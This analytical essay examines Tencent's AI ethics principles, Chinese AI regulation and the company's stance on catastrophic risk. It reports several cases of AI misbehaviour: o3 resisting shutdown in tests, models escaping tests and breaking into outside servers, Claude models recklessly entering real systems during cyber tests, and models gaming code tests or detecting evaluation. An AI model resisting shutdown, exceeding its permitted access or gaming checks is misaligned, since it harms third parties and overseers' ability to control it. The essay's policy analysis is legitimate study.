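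Sheehan and Singer conclude that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. ARCC covers the secondary concerns but not political content. This matters for reading Tencent's claims about safety, because the Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and TC260's first framework lists "ideological security" among the things that AI content can threaten. A Chinese model might pass a demanding safety review because it reliably refuses political questions, in which case readers could infer little from the result about whether it helps someone make a pathogen.

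China had no general AI law by November 2026. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, mentions AI but mostly commits the state to support research, improve ethical norms and monitor risks. The courts have gone further on compensation. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion in which the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a victim must show both harm and fault by the provider. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care when a system is more autonomous. Courts could perhaps look to TC260's voluntary guidelines when deciding how much care was reasonable, which would give the guidelines some legal force.

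### The government's position in late 2026

On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on an AI law, 钛媒体 reported. It went further on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head, promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can try new products under supervision. In return, developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

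Tencent publishes no record of incidents now, so a duty to disclose them could change its position considerably. But Wang gave no date for the law, and the coverage doesn't specify whether companies would have to disclose incidents to the public or only to regulators.

Two weeks later the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan wrote that in an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, one of the two Carnegie analysts, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also notes that some may take the essay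 as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key term as a looser "intelligence burst".

The warning is one sentence in a long essay about global governance. Qing also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing's remedies include red lines and a system of laws, monitoring and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Since countries distrust one another, Qing proposes that they start with less sensitive work such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That may well build trust, but it would not directly address the risk of a model with goals of its own. Qing does not call for slower development.

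Zhong Yan (2026) addressed companies more directly in a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, written after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong wrote that the world's leading AI companies should develop AI cautiously, fit their models with guardrails and make sure frontier models are safe to deploy. Zhong blames the American preference for market-led development, but the advice applies equally to Tencent.

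### Independent ethics or political alignment?

Seng Yee Lau, the Tencent executive who proposed "AI for Good" in Dubai, made the clearest case for the company's independence. In a 2019 *Financial Times* interview, summarised by the marketing publication WARC, he traced Tech for Good to the idea that human good comes from within the individual, not from government enforcement. He said a growing company should ask "what's the soul of the company".

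Lau also said in the interview that Tencent cared about privacy all the more because it had started as a social network. He called the European Union's data protection law "a huge inspiration" and said Tencent must keep its integrity "above the requirements of the law". A company can do this where the law sets a minimum standard for protecting users' data, but the principle does not help when the law requires the company to remove a user's post. WeChat receives frequent demands from the Chinese authorities to censor politically sensitive posts, and WARC does not quote Lau on how Tencent responds.

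Two years later the slogan had a more obvious political use. Beijing was by then campaigning against its large internet platforms. The market regulator had just announced 22 fines of 500,000 yuan (about $77,000) each for irregularities in merger deals, five of them against Tencent. The sums were trivial for Tencent, but there were also reports that regulators might block a merger it had planned between two live-streaming companies. Feng's *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference* describes the speech Ma gave by audio link that July. Ma spoke about using AI to look for new stars, repeated "tech for good" and avoided the subject of the crackdown. Feng thought Ma's appearance might signal that he was in favor with Beijing.

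Both readings have some merit. Tencent's research institute started Tech for Good in 2017, well before the campaign, so the company did not invent the phrase to placate regulators. ARCC's requirement that people be able to challenge an AI's decision also went beyond the government's eight principles. But a slogan can begin sincerely and later become politically useful, and by 2026 the official vocabulary was almost the same as Tencent's. The planning agency called for transparency, privacy, and controllable and trustworthy AI in the "AI for good" section of its July 2026 action plan. *People's Daily* ran a discussion in September on guiding AI "for good". It is hard to tell who borrowed from whom, particularly as the United Nations has used "AI for Good" as a conference title since 2017.

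A case where Tencent's idea of good conflicted with what the government wanted would be better evidence, but there seems to be no public case in which Tencent cited Tech for Good to resist an official demand. Its principles also don't specify who should have control when they call for AI to be "controllable". Sheehan and Singer point out that the party fears AI escaping human control partly because it would then escape the party's control as well. A WeChat user might want protection from both AI and censorship, but Tencent's principles don't explicitly offer any protection from censorship.

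Political alignment may be less of a problem for catastrophic risk than for speech, though, because neither Tencent nor the government gains from a model that deceives its testers or helps a terrorist make a weapon. If Tencent followed TC260's framework closely and published the results, its commitments on these dangers would be considerably stronger than the ones it wrote for itself.

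## What does Tencent say about catastrophic AI risk?

Tencent's most direct statement on catastrophic risk (the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control over the future) dates from 2019. In his World Economic Forum article on ARCC, Jason Si wrote that "worries about the extinction of humanity" should not stop people from pursuing a better future with new technologies. He meant extinction caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most mental work. Tencent's leaders have since warned of painful change and promised that most people will benefit from AGI. They don't seem to have said publicly what the company would do if one of its models stopped following human instructions.

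### The 2019 argument

Si covers extinction in a few sentences. Spelled out, his argument has four premises:

1. Every innovation carries risks, so risk alone is no reason to give up a technology.
2. AI could make the future much better, so giving it up would have a real cost.
3. People can compare AI's benefits with its risks and make sure that the benefits are substantially larger.
4. The risks that matter are foreseeable, so people can take precautions in time.

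Few people would dispute the first two. The third is harder to apply to extinction than to ordinary accidents, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits. Even a small chance of extinction could therefore outweigh a large and likely gain. Si doesn't say how small the chance would have to be.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and Si himself gives reasons to doubt it. He lists "lack of foresight" and unintended behaviour among AI's existing problems, and writes that people are marching into "unmapped territory". In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which Tencent has since signed, it and 16 other companies acknowledge that AI brings "unpredictable risks", which also casts doubt on the premise. A state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), or CAICT, goes further in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report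 on AI safety governance that thanks Tencent for its support. CAICT says that researchers cannot predict from theory which new abilities will appear as models grow, and cannot precisely control the limits of those abilities through training.

Si could reply that developers can foresee a risk without knowing its details, just as a city pays for a fire brigade without knowing where the next fire will start. Developers can expect some models to behave in ways nobody intended, so they can test models before release, limit what the models can access and keep a way to shut them down. This version of the premise is reasonable, but it also makes extinction by AI a foreseeable risk, since Si mentions that people worry about it. He suggests no precaution against extinction beyond the general principle that people should stay in charge.

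### Tencent's statements since 2023

Pony Ma sounded more worried in 2023. Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of “huge pain” ahead as AI advances* quotes his preface to that year's social value report, where he wrote that AI might raise human well-being to a new stage "but could also inflict huge pain". Dao Insights noted that China's other technology leaders had been quiet about the dangers, so Ma was unusually open. But he attributed the pain to a process of radical change, which sounds more like social upheaval than extinction. Si was vaguer that July. Wang (2023), in *Tencent report discusses impact of AI*, quotes him as writing that AI's progress "triggers concern" and that people should rethink its impact. (Cheng, who left China Literature in May 2023, does not seem to have joined this discussion.)

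At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, questioned the focus on AGI. In Tencent's *Unlocking AI for All and Bringing Value Within Reach* (2026), he says that people tend to imagine "one big super system", but that many types of models serve different purposes. His reasons are commercial: industries need different tools, AI that costs too much won't spread, and customers want to choose.

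Tong doesn't argue that AI would be easier to control if it remained a collection of specialised tools. That might be true, but Tencent's Hunyuan models are already fairly general. AAP's *Tencent Cloud at Davos*, a company release, reports that Hunyuan 2.0 has 406 billion parameters and that Hunyuan supports more than 900 of Tencent's internal business scenarios, from online meetings to games and advertising. A model that specialises in breaking into computers or designing pathogens can also be dangerous.

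A few months later, Ma was treating AGI as close. In the preface to Tencent's social value report for 2025, published in 2026, he describes the present as the window before AGI arrives, a precious time for companies, society and individuals to prepare. He says AI that will always reassure and benefit people must have good as its foundation, safety as its precondition and wide access as its direction. If everyone agreed to work this way, he writes, most people in an age of AGI would gain ability, dignity and plenty (能力、尊严与富足), and the most vulnerable would be noticed, given opportunities and treated gently.

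This promise about who benefits from AGI assumes that people will still be able to distribute those benefits. Ma writes that AI's risks may be hidden in bias, algorithms or misuse. "Algorithms" could perhaps include a system that pursues its own goals, but he doesn't elaborate. He also wants every WeChat user to be able to "raise" vast numbers of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks, with personality, memory and the feel of a living person. If a billion people had such agents, it would matter much more whether the agents reliably did what they were told.

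The company's emphasis had changed little by 4 November 2026, when Xi Dan, a senior vice president, spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to 北京商报 (2026), a Beijing business newspaper, he said that people are the measure of AI's development and that leading companies should invest in computing power and data centres. The newspaper's report doesn't mention catastrophic risk. Tencent launched Hy4 on the same day with its statement on cybersecurity and biological safety. That statement, which was about people misusing the model, is probably Tencent's clearest acknowledgement so far that a model could contribute to severe harm.

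### Misuse and misalignment

Tech for Good is about whether people use technology well, while the debate on catastrophic risk also covers whether a capable system will do what its makers intend.

The second question arises because developers don't write a large model's behaviour line by line. They train the model by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure, which never quite matches what they want. A model scored on whether its programs pass certain tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to write bad ones that pass anyway. A more capable model can find more unintended ways to score well, and may detect when it is being tested. A system can therefore do harm even when both its developer and its user mean well.

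Some experimental evidence supports this. CAICT describes tests by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. The setting was artificial, and o3 is now an old model.

Tencent comes close to discussing this problem twice in its 2025 social value report. Martin Lau, the company's president, warns that a platform that deploys AI at scale quickly copies any mistake in how people defined a problem, and that more efficient technology spreads the mistake faster. Alignment researchers worry similarly about systems that pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Lau proposes letting the people affected help design the system. That should help a developer choose the right goal, but it can't show whether the model has learned it.

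In the chapter on AI for Good, Tencent also claims that AI learns empathy, responsibility and constructive thinking when people use it widely on social problems. This is the closest the company comes to a theory of how AI acquires good values, and the chapter gives no evidence for it. If models learned values from their users, they would learn from fraudsters as well as charity workers. Tencent recognises that human interaction is complicated and proposes to guide users in a positive direction, but a model could still learn to sound empathetic without becoming any safer.

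### Catastrophe or present harms?

People who worry about catastrophe argue that companies are trying to build systems more capable than humans without a reliable way to make those systems follow human intentions. They say precautions have to come first because there may be no second chance after a serious failure.

Some prominent figures in China share this view. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed a statement in Shanghai calling for red lines on AI behaviour. Yao also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions, as does Xue Lan, who spoke at Tencent's summit in December 2025. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that the association's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic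 or existential risks". The November 2026 warning in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, raised similar concerns.

Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University, argue in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* that treating AI as a tool is short-sighted because it leads people to overlook the risks of a system that becomes an actor in its own right. They also doubt that regulators can identify and classify all the risks in advance, which directly challenges Si's fourth premise. Because their argument is mostly philosophical, it is better at explaining why a superintelligent system might be a new kind of problem than at showing how likely such a system is.

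Yang has also worked on a newer slogan from the Tencent Research Institute, that AI should put people at ease and "magnify" them (让人放心，把人放大). In the booklet *放心与放大*, Yang Qingfeng and Li Kaiyang (2026) take the first half to mean that people must be able to understand a system's decisions, halt it at key moments and trace who is responsible. A right to halt the system is more useful against loss of control than anything in Tencent's 2026 principles, but the booklet carries a disclaimer that its views are not the institute's.

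The argument for focusing on present harms is that AI already invents facts, spreads bias and helps fraudsters, while extinction remains a forecast, so a government with limited money and attention should deal with the harms it can observe. CAICT describes a worldwide shift from "macro" risks towards risks that hold back the use of AI in industry, and largely shares that emphasis. It reports that current language models make things up in more than 10% of their outputs, and that models that also handle images or sound do so in more than 30%. In the United States, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt, and that drastic policies aimed at superintelligence could do more harm than good.

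These positions overlap more than the argument between them suggests. CAICT describes models that deceive testers and wants companies to prepare for unknown risks. Both sides can support testing, incident reports and a reliable off switch. They disagree about what to do when a company has a useful model that might be very dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone. Whether to hold it back depends largely on whether people could correct the mistake afterwards. A bank can compensate customers if a biased system refuses them loans, but Tencent cannot recall the weights of Hy4. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for a company that gives its models away than for one that keeps them on its own servers.

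### What Tencent has signed

In May 2024, sixteen companies made the main international promise on catastrophic risk, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks and, as MLex (2025) reports, to define when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

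Tencent does not appear to have signed the Seoul commitments. According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. A December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists two more Chinese signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax, but not Tencent. Tencent has invested in both Zhipu, as The Hindu reported, and MiniMax, but these investments don't bind it to either company's promises.

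Tencent did sign the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024. Their signatories promise to:

- appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and set "realistic" risk baselines
- attack their own models in tests before releasing or updating them
- prepare for security incidents, including who is accountable and what to improve afterwards
- tell the public about a model's limits and potential risks
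- take suitable safety measures when they release open models

Singer finds these very similar to the Seoul commitments, sometimes in identical language, and more thorough on data security and open models. But unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese text does not centre on red lines and what a company does when a model crosses one. So Tencent has promised to test its models, but not to withhold one that fails. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show it welcomed AI.

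A revised Chinese text followed in July 2025, and the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) reprinted it in full. The revision adds international cooperation and a promise to prevent misuse of AI in high-risk situations. It also drops a phrase from the 2024 version about studying "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which makes it stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control. The revised text names no company signatories. Elmgren and colleagues describe it as a second round of commitments that did not include DeepSeek, though a reader commented that it was a work plan companies had not yet signed. Either way, there seems to be no evidence that Tencent signed it.

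Tencent had not published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, and it is unclear whether it has published one since. It could build on the detailed Chinese framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025, which covers misuse, accidents, systemic risks and loss of control, and sets yellow and red lines for dangerous abilities. Signing the Seoul commitments would not guarantee much by itself, since Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their promises.

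### An example: Claude's break-ins during tests

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in the summer of 2026 that show why the difference matters. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models entered real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

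The testers wanted to measure a danger and had not asked the models to attack real organisations, so nobody was misusing the technology. The table shows what each set of rules would probably have required of a company in this position.

| Rules | Before the tests | After the break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| ARCC | Protect the system against accidents and keep people in charge | Explain what happened, take responsibility and give relief to those harmed |
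| Tencent's 2026 principles | Identify risks during research and set red lines | Respond quickly and improve protective measures |
| A frontier safety framework | Decide which hacking abilities are dangerous, test for them and plan safeguards | Compare the results with the thresholds, then strengthen safeguards or hold the model back |

Of the three, ARCC would have helped the organisations that Claude entered the most, because only ARCC clearly offers relief to people harmed by AI. It would have been less useful to the engineers beforehand, because it treats testing as a way to make AI safe before use, and here the harm happened during the test. "Keep people in charge" is a sound rule, but an engineer also needs to know who should check the network connection and who can stop the run.

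Tencent's 2026 principles explicitly cover research, so they would have applied from the start. But a company could follow them by correcting the configuration and telling nobody. That would fix the human error, but the model would be just as reckless the next time it had access to a real system. A proper response would also require testing whether the model stops when it encounters signs that its target is real.

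A frontier safety framework would have included tests of this kind. The break-ins happened even though METR lists Anthropic among the companies with a published framework. A threshold for hacking ability can help a company decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't keep a model inside its test environment. The framework would also need rules for containing a model during testing and for telling outsiders when containment fails.

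Tencent could face the same problem, since it also attacks its own systems to find weaknesses and its models are becoming more capable. Its strict deadline for containing network intrusions appears to cover attacks on Tencent, not attacks by its models on others.
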